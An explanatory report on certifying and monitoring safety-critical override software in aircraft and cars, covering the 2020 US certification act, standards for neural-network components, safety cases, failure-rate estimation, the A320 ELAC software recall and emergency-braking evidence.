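Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act directs the FAA to make manufacturers of large airliners disclose any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical function or changes the aircraft's flight path or airspeed. Manufacturers must describe each system's design, purpose and failure modes, and they face civil penalties if they knowingly withhold this information. The Act's description of these systems is close to a legal definition of override software and would plainly have covered MCAS. Under this requirement, manufacturers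 no longer decide whether a function is new enough to mention.

The FAA must also review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about human factors before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. The four seconds that Boeing allowed for a pilot's response would be such an assumption. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and protects them from interference by their managers.

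Implementation has been uneven. The FAA has taken over the approval of individual designees. In its 2024 circular on system safety, it asks for better records of pilot response times but still lets engineers count a pilot's correction as certain. The National Transportation Safety Board had asked the FAA in 2019 for better tools and methods to validate such assumptions. Without data on how ordinary crews respond when surprised, an FAA specialist validating a response time makes the same kind of judgement as Boeing did, though with less incentive to be optimistic.

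The Act also created a panel of outside experts to examine manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel's February 2024 report on Boeing contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel considered Boeing's reorganisation of its designees an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings. It also found that human factors received less attention than their importance warranted, and that pilots had too little influence on design.

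Congress relaxed one of its own reforms. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, a deadline that the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed. Congress exempted both that month, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The compromise addresses the alerts that distracted the crews of the two lost aircraft and avoids making pilots switch between alerting systems within one fleet, but it leaves the older system on new aircraft.

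### Why a learned model cannot be traced to requirements

Disclosure and special conditions work when the manufacturer can explain what its software does. Explaining it is harder when a neural network decides whether there is a pedestrian in front of the car. The network is a long formula with perhaps ten million adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program shows the network labelled images and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the network's errors. Engineers do not choose the individual weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

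DO-178C expects engineers to trace each requirement down to the code, which they cannot fully do for a neural network that detects pedestrians. They can write that the car shall detect a pedestrian at 40 metres, but nobody can write the next level down, which would define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The code that multiplies the weights is short and easy to trace, but it would be the same if the network recognised other objects. Structural coverage is also of little use, since one image may exercise nearly every line. Engineers also cannot identify and remove weights that serve no requirement, as they would with lines of code.

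Developers can instead trace requirements to data. From the requirement to brake for pedestrians at night, they derive how many night-time images they need, at which distances and in what weather. They then test the trained network on images that were not used in training. Others can inspect this work, but average accuracy can hide failures in rare cases. If 100 of 100,000 test images show somebody pushing a bicycle, a network that misses all 100 and makes no other mistake is 99.9 per cent accurate.

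The ordinary code around a learned model also needs review. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her, including between a vehicle and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path correctly. Better training data might have made the classification steadier, but discarding the record was an ordinary requirement that a reviewer could have questioned.

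### Rules and standards for learned models

Several organisations have tried to replace the broken chain with other evidence. The table compares three of their documents.

| Document | Status | Main evidence | Authority the operator cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness | EASA published the proposal in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026 | Defined operating conditions, control of data and training, tests on unseen data, explainable outputs, human factors | Outside the proposal, which covers AI that assists people or works under their supervision |
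| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Joint draft, still unpublished in mid-2025 | Requirements for the model and its data, records of training, proof that the installed model behaves like the trained one | Left to the engineers who design the whole system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO published it in December 2024, and manufacturers follow it voluntarily | Safety requirements for the AI, analysis of data and model errors, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Neither forbidden nor specifically approved |

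EASA sorts aviation AI into three levels according to how much authority people keep. Level 1 software assists a person, for example by highlighting a runway on a display. Level 2 software may decide and act, but a person supervises it and can step in. Level 3 software acts with little or no human supervision. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, so a learned model whose override the pilot could not cancel would need later rules or a special condition. EASA planned a second proposal to adapt the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

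The joint SAE and EUROCAE document is meant to be used alongside ARP4754B and DO-178C. Its first edition focuses on models that developers train in advance and then freeze, which excludes software that keeps learning in flight. Freezing makes approval manageable because the authority evaluates the same model that passengers will fly with, but it doesn't help the model handle situations missing from the training data.

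ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO publishes when industry wants guidance before experts have agreed on a full standard. ISO has to review a PAS after three years, so a decision on this one is due in late 2027. Like ISO 21448, it lets developers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

In aviation, then, none of these documents gives a learned model authority that the pilot cannot take back. They have had little bearing on cars, many of which already use neural networks to recognise obstacles and brake in response. FMVSS 127 tests a car's performance regardless of the technique used, and it bans a dedicated off switch. Once manufacturers have to comply, a learned model in an American car could hold authority that the driver cannot disable before setting off, even though no AI standard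 has approved it. How easily the driver could cancel braking in progress would depend on the manufacturer.

An aircraft developer who does not want to wait can enclose the learned model in a runtime monitor if the monitor enforces a limit on something easy to measure, such as height or speed.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800's requirement for an argument comes from an older idea, the safety case. In a safety case, developers claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, break that claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

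The developers of the emergency brake with a limiter would support their claim about false full braking with one claim about how often the main software raises false alarms, another about how many of those the limiter lets through, and a third that the two do not fail for the same reason. A reader can challenge the third claim by asking whether heavy spray could make both fail. A completed checklist could show that every test took place but omit that the conclusion depends on dry weather.

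UL 4600, which the American standards body UL published in 2020 and last revised in 2023, applies this approach to vehicles that drive themselves. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but does not prescribe a particular test or design. It also gives long lists of things developers must consider, such as unusual road users, worn sensors and poor maintenance. A developer of override software can borrow this structure but must also address disagreements between driver and software, because the standard is written for vehicles that no human supervises.

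In the most serious objection to safety cases, Nancy Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the type had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

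Supporters reply that a good safety case has to include the arguments against it. John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, for example, propose that developers record each serious doubt, investigate it and either answer it or change the design. An assessor can then examine the doubts as well as the claims, and notice if suspiciously few doubts were recorded. Supporters can also point out that checklists did not protect Boeing from optimism, since its engineers fitted their assumption about pilots into an established procedure.

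The reply works only if somebody knows enough to find the missing doubt and is independent enough to insist on it. A team that never considered that two vanes could freeze would not record that as a doubt either. A safety case therefore works better alongside prescribed tests than in place of them, because the tests catch known weaknesses even when everybody involved is confident. UL 4600's assessor can refuse to endorse the argument, but the manufacturer can still sell the vehicle unless a regulator or a contract requires the endorsement.

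## Checking the system in service and after each software change

Approval depends on predictions, such as how often an emergency brake will stop a car when it shouldn't and how many drivers will manage to cancel the braking. Once the software is in use, its developers can compare these predictions with what happens, provided the vehicle records the relevant events. They also have to repeat some of the earlier checks each time they change the software.

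### What to record

| Event | What to record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| The software intervenes | Sensor readings before and after, the command, the software version | Whether the intervention was warranted |
| The operator responds | When and how hard the operator brakes, steers or tries to cancel | Whether operators behave as the hazard assessment assumed |
| The software almost intervenes | How close it came to the trigger, and what happened next | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
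| The software switches itself off | The reason and the duration | How often the protection is missing |
| The operator brakes or swerves hard, or crashes, without an intervention | The same data as for an intervention | Possible missed interventions |

Near-triggers, the encounters in which the system almost intervened, deserve more attention than they usually get. Suppose an emergency brake acts when impact is less than 0.9 seconds away, and the recorder also keeps encounters that came within 1.1 seconds of impact without triggering it. If drivers avoided the obstacle in 990 of 1,000 such encounters, raising the threshold to 1.1 seconds would interrupt 990 drivers who didn't need the brake and help at most ten.

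Detailed records can also expose failures that nobody on board notices. Ashmore and colleagues describe a front-line military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft coasted until the computers were running again, and the pilot felt nothing. Dozens of these aircraft were already in service when a weapons test that happened to need extensive telemetry revealed the failure.

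Airliners record flight data continuously, but a car may keep no data at all. American rules for crash recorders set the trigger for saving data at a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared reduces speed by only about 4 km/h in that time, so a car that stops for no reason and is not hit may leave no record unless its manufacturer stores more than the rules require.

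### Computing the two failure rates

Suppose 100,000 cars are each driven 400 hours a year, or 40 million hours altogether, and their emergency brakes intervene 8,000 times in that year. Reviewers examine a random 400 of these interventions and judge 60, or 15 per cent, to be unwarranted. That implies about 1,200 unwarranted interventions a year, or one every 33,000 hours of driving. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 920 to 1,480 a year.

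The reviewers' judgement is a larger source of error. To call an intervention unwarranted, they have to decide what would have happened without it. They can replay the scene in simulation with automatic braking disabled, but they must still assume what the driver would have done. A driver who pressed the accelerator during the braking may have seen a way round the obstacle, or may have hit the wrong pedal in a panic.

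Sampling does not work for the most dangerous wrongful interventions, because they are too rare. If the hazard assessment allows one wrongful full stop in 10 million hours, this fleet should average no more than four a year, and a sample of one intervention in 20 has an 81 per cent chance of missing all four. The team therefore has to review every full stop. If it found twelve wrongful ones in a year, it could be fairly sure that the software exceeds the limit, since a fleet that just met the limit would have twelve or more in fewer than one year in 1,000.

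Missed interventions are harder to count because software that fails to detect an obstacle has nothing to log. Engineers have to find these cases in other records, and they can roughly estimate how many are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose crash recorders reveal 60 missed interventions and insurance claims reveal 50, with 30 on both lists. The claims include half of the recorders' cases. If the two lists are independent, the claims also include about half of all missed interventions, so the total is about 100. Adding these to the 6,800 warranted interventions gives about 6,900 emergencies, of which the software missed about 1.4 per cent.

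That estimate is probably too low. Severe crashes are more likely than minor ones to appear on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. An emergency in which the driver saved herself may appear on neither list. Counts of successes, such as the F-16 rescues, do not measure either kind of omission.

### China Airlines flight 202

A system can have a serious fault despite a long record without trouble. Ashmore and colleagues report 8.7 million uneventful flights before China Airlines flight 202, an A330, lost its three primary flight control computers in Taipei.

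Before the event, a statistician could have correctly concluded from those 8.7 million flights, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure occurred on fewer than one flight in 2.9 million. After the event, the best estimate is one in 8.7 million, with a range from one in 1.6 million to one in 340 million. The record was reassuring about the average flight, but it did not reveal that a single mechanism could disable all three computers.

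According to the Taiwanese investigators, the failure could occur only if the pilot was moving the rudder pedals while the channels in each computer were unusually far out of sync. The channels compare their rudder commands continuously, so the difference between them must have come close to the permitted limit on some earlier landings. A record of the largest difference on each landing might have revealed this years earlier. But someone would first have had to decide that an internal comparison was worth recording, and the people most likely to think of that would also have been the most likely to fix the comparison.

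### The Airbus A320's elevator computers

The next case began with a recent software update. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 with 124 people on board, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control was switching between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll.

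The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the investigation record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that the airline told the FAA that the second ELAC was faulty and that it had replaced the unit.

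Replacing a faulty unit would normally have resolved the problem, but Airbus suspected that it affected the whole fleet. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspect software version, L104, was an update that FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes as designed to protect against loss of control in flight.

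#### The emergency directives

EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, although the aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. For most aircraft, this meant going back to the previous software version, L103+.

AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* puts the number of recalled aircraft at more than 6,000. About 11,300 were in operation, according to The National (2025). Its industry sources said that about two-thirds needed only the older software, while hundreds might need new hardware and spend weeks out of service. In the United States, the directive covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 needed the work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour for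 each.

This was a drastic response to a loss of 100 feet. The authorities acted before anyone had established the cause because, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. That is defensible when the hazard is catastrophic and the remedy takes three hours.

#### What investigators have concluded since

Investigators have not determined the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report of January 2026 mentions a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor and attributes that finding to Airbus. Investigators have examined the ELACs at Thales, the French manufacturer, and sent other components to their makers. NTSB Reports lists the investigation as ongoing.

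EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, also calls the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It still bans L104 in the affected aircraft but allows later versions that Airbus has approved for them.

The source of the suspected radiation is disputed too. A BBC article reposted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a specialist named Dyer, who has studied radiation and aircraft electronics for decades and suspects a cosmic ray from a distant exploding star. If he is right, the hazard exists on every flight, not only during solar storms. The question may remain unresolved, because a particle that changes a stored value without damaging the chip leaves no physical trace.

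### Verifying an update

Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* how new software could make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which is called a single event upset. Memory with error-correcting codes can repair many of these changes, but it does not protect values inside the processor. The main defence is voting between channels, and software can add another by keeping spare copies of critical values.

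Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and that had too little protection in software. He contrasts it with the Airbus A380 landing gear software he worked on in the early 2000s, which kept three copies of each critical value, restored any copy that differed, and counted the corruptions. The count records corruptions that might have caused a failure without this protection. Daniels would like to see the counts because he suspects that upsets are common at cruising altitude. If airlines collected them, engineers could estimate how often an unprotected function would fail.

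#### Change impact analysis

DO-178C and ISO 26262 both require a change impact analysis, in which engineers work out what a change could affect and which checks they must repeat. They can start with the links between requirements, code and tests. If a programmer changes the angle at which stall protection acts, the links lead to the tests on either side of the old limit. Engineers also have to consider effects that the links don't show, including those on timing, memory use and data that several functions share.

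A change can also expose an old fault elsewhere in the system. Ashmore and colleagues cite a failure at NATS, the British air traffic control company, where recent changes had exposed a latent fault in a flight-data server. The server shut down, and so did its backup, which ran the same software. The failure affected up to 1,900 flights. Retesting only the changed code would not have found the fault.

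If Daniels has guessed correctly about L104, it would have been useful to test whether the new function relied on a value that nothing else checked. Fault injection could have shown this, but tests with healthy hardware could not. Suppose the function holds 50 critical values of 32 bits each. Flipping each of the 1,600 bits at 1,000 different moments takes 1.6 million simulated runs. At one second per run, 100 processors would finish in under five hours.

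Dividing the work between companies makes such gaps more likely. According to a message in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, Thales told Reuters that the function in question ran in software outside its responsibility. The people who best understand the computer's weaknesses may then never see the function that depends on it.

#### Staged release and going back

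A manufacturer can release an update to a few vehicles first, which limits the harm if the update is faulty. But a rare fault can take a long time to appear in a small group. If 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, a fault that occurs once in a million hours will appear about every three weeks. With 60 aircraft, the first case would take almost six years on average. A staged release is good at catching frequent faults, but test engineers still have to find the rare ones.

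Another precaution is to run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare their commands. For an emergency brake, this would show when the new version would have braked and the old one did not. It cannot show how the driver would have reacted to the braking.

Going back to the old version worked well for the A320 because L103+ was available and had a service record. It also removed whatever protection L104 had added, so the authorities accepted a known old hazard to avoid a suspected new one. Reverting is sometimes unacceptable because the previous version is the one with the hazard. For example, the US Department of Transportation records earlier directives that required airlines to replace older ELAC standards with newer ones. Ashmore and colleagues similarly say that running an old version alongside a new one to protect against shared faults is unsuitable if the new version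 fixes a safety problem.

### Crashes prevented by emergency braking

There is much more field evidence for cars, because millions of them have emergency braking and they crash often enough to compare. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes in 22 states between cars with the optional system and cars of the same models without it. Cars with collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often per insured year, and their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56 per cent lower.

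The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. In its 2025 results, which draw on 98 million vehicles and 21 million crashes, emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Studies using different methods have found similar results, so a large benefit is hard to doubt, even though buyers of optional safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

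The evidence on pedestrians is weaker. Cicchino found in 2022 that automatic braking with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. PARTS estimated a reduction of only 9 per cent for a wider group of crashes that included cyclists.

### Complaints and recalls over false braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of unexpected braking in about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. It had received 278 complaints, or one for every 6,100 vehicles, and six of them alleged a collision with minor injuries. The agency widened the investigation to about 3 million vehicles in 2024. Nobody can convert the complaints into a rate of wrongful intervention, because most drivers who experience one false stop probably never report it, and some reports describe braking that was warranted by something the driver had not seen.

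Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in the United States in 2019 because their emergency brakes could respond to obstacles that did not exist. In October 2021 Tesla sent a software update to cars testing its driver-assistance features. A communication error between two processors then began to cause false warnings and could trigger the emergency brakes. Owners noticed within hours. Tesla withdrew the update, sent out a corrected version within days and formally recalled 11,704 cars. Unlike the fault suspected in L104, this one occurred often enough to be noticed in a small group of cars.

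### Why the harms cannot simply be subtracted from the benefits

The benefit is expressed as a percentage of crashes, while complaints are a count of events, most of them harmless, from an unknown total. Even if both were counts of crashes, they would be hard to compare, because the usual measure of benefit counts crashes in which the equipped car hits the vehicle ahead, while a car that brakes wrongly is more likely to be hit from behind.

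In Cicchino's 2017 study, cars with warning and automatic braking hit other vehicles half as often as cars without, but were struck from behind 20 per cent more often. If a group of cars without the system hit 1,000 vehicles and was hit by 1,000, the same group with it would hit 500 and be hit by 1,200, a net saving of 300 crashes instead of 500. However, many of the extra 200 would not result from wrongful interventions. A car that correctly stops for an obstacle can also surprise the driver behind, and this will happen less as more of the following cars get emergency braking. The 20 per cent figure also comes from early systems.

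Some study designs can make the harm look like a benefit. To correct for differences in how much people drive, researchers often compare crashes that the system should prevent with crashes it should not affect. A 2019 University of Michigan study of General Motors cars used crashes in which the car was struck from behind as the unaffected kind. With the numbers above, the ratio of striking to struck falls from 1 to 500/1,200, or 0.42, so this method would give a 58 per cent reduction when the true figure is 50.

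A fair comparison would count all injury crashes for cars with and without the system, whether the car struck another or was struck. This will become harder once every new car has emergency braking, because the cars without it will all be older. Even if the system clearly reduces injury crashes overall, the manufacturer should still repair a false-braking defect if it can do so without causing more missed interventions. Regulators therefore have good reason to investigate false-braking complaints while also requiring the system. These investigations are more urgent under FMVSS 127, because a driver without a dedicated off switch has to wait for the manufacturer's repair.

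### What regulators require after release

Aviation has the strictest arrangements. In the United States, the holder of a design approval must generally report specified failures to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them, and airlines file their own reports, as JetBlue did. If a regulator finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. The public can normally comment first. EASA consulted for two weeks on its 2026 directive, but the FAA skipped consultation in November 2025 because of the risk to passengers.

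American carmakers must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. The deadline runs from the manufacturer's own decision, so a company that investigates slowly has more time to report. Larger manufacturers also submit regular summaries of complaints, injury claims and other warning signs. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required separate reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or systems that both steer and control speed. The order does not cover emergency braking by itself.

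ISO 26262 calls for monitoring in the field for malfunctions, and ISO 21448 calls for monitoring for hazardous scenarios that the developers had not foreseen. Neither specifies which interventions to record or what rate should lead a manufacturer to withdraw the function. A manufacturer can therefore comply whether its monitoring would detect twelve wrongful full stops a year or it only waits for complaints.

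UN Regulation 156 deals with software updates, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. An authority must certify the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the certificate lasts three years. For each update, the manufacturer has to:

- identify the software versions before and after, and the vehicles that will receive the update;
- assess whether the update affects any approved system, or anything else needed for safe operation;
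- seek an extension or a new approval if an approved system no longer matches its approval;
- inform the user, and make sure the vehicle returns to the previous version or a safe state if installation fails.

The last requirement covers an update that fails to install, but would not by itself help with one that installs correctly and then makes the vehicle brake for shadows. The regulation also relies on the manufacturer to recognise that a change matters before the authority looks at it, the same discretion Boeing had when its staff decided how to describe MCAS.

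The United States does not apply Regulation 156, and manufacturers there can generally send out an update without prior approval. They remain responsible for defects, and federal law prohibits them from knowingly disabling equipment that a safety standard requires. Once manufacturers have to comply with FMVSS 127, this prohibition could stop a company from responding to false alarms by switching off emergency braking across its fleet, even for the few days it needs to write a fix.
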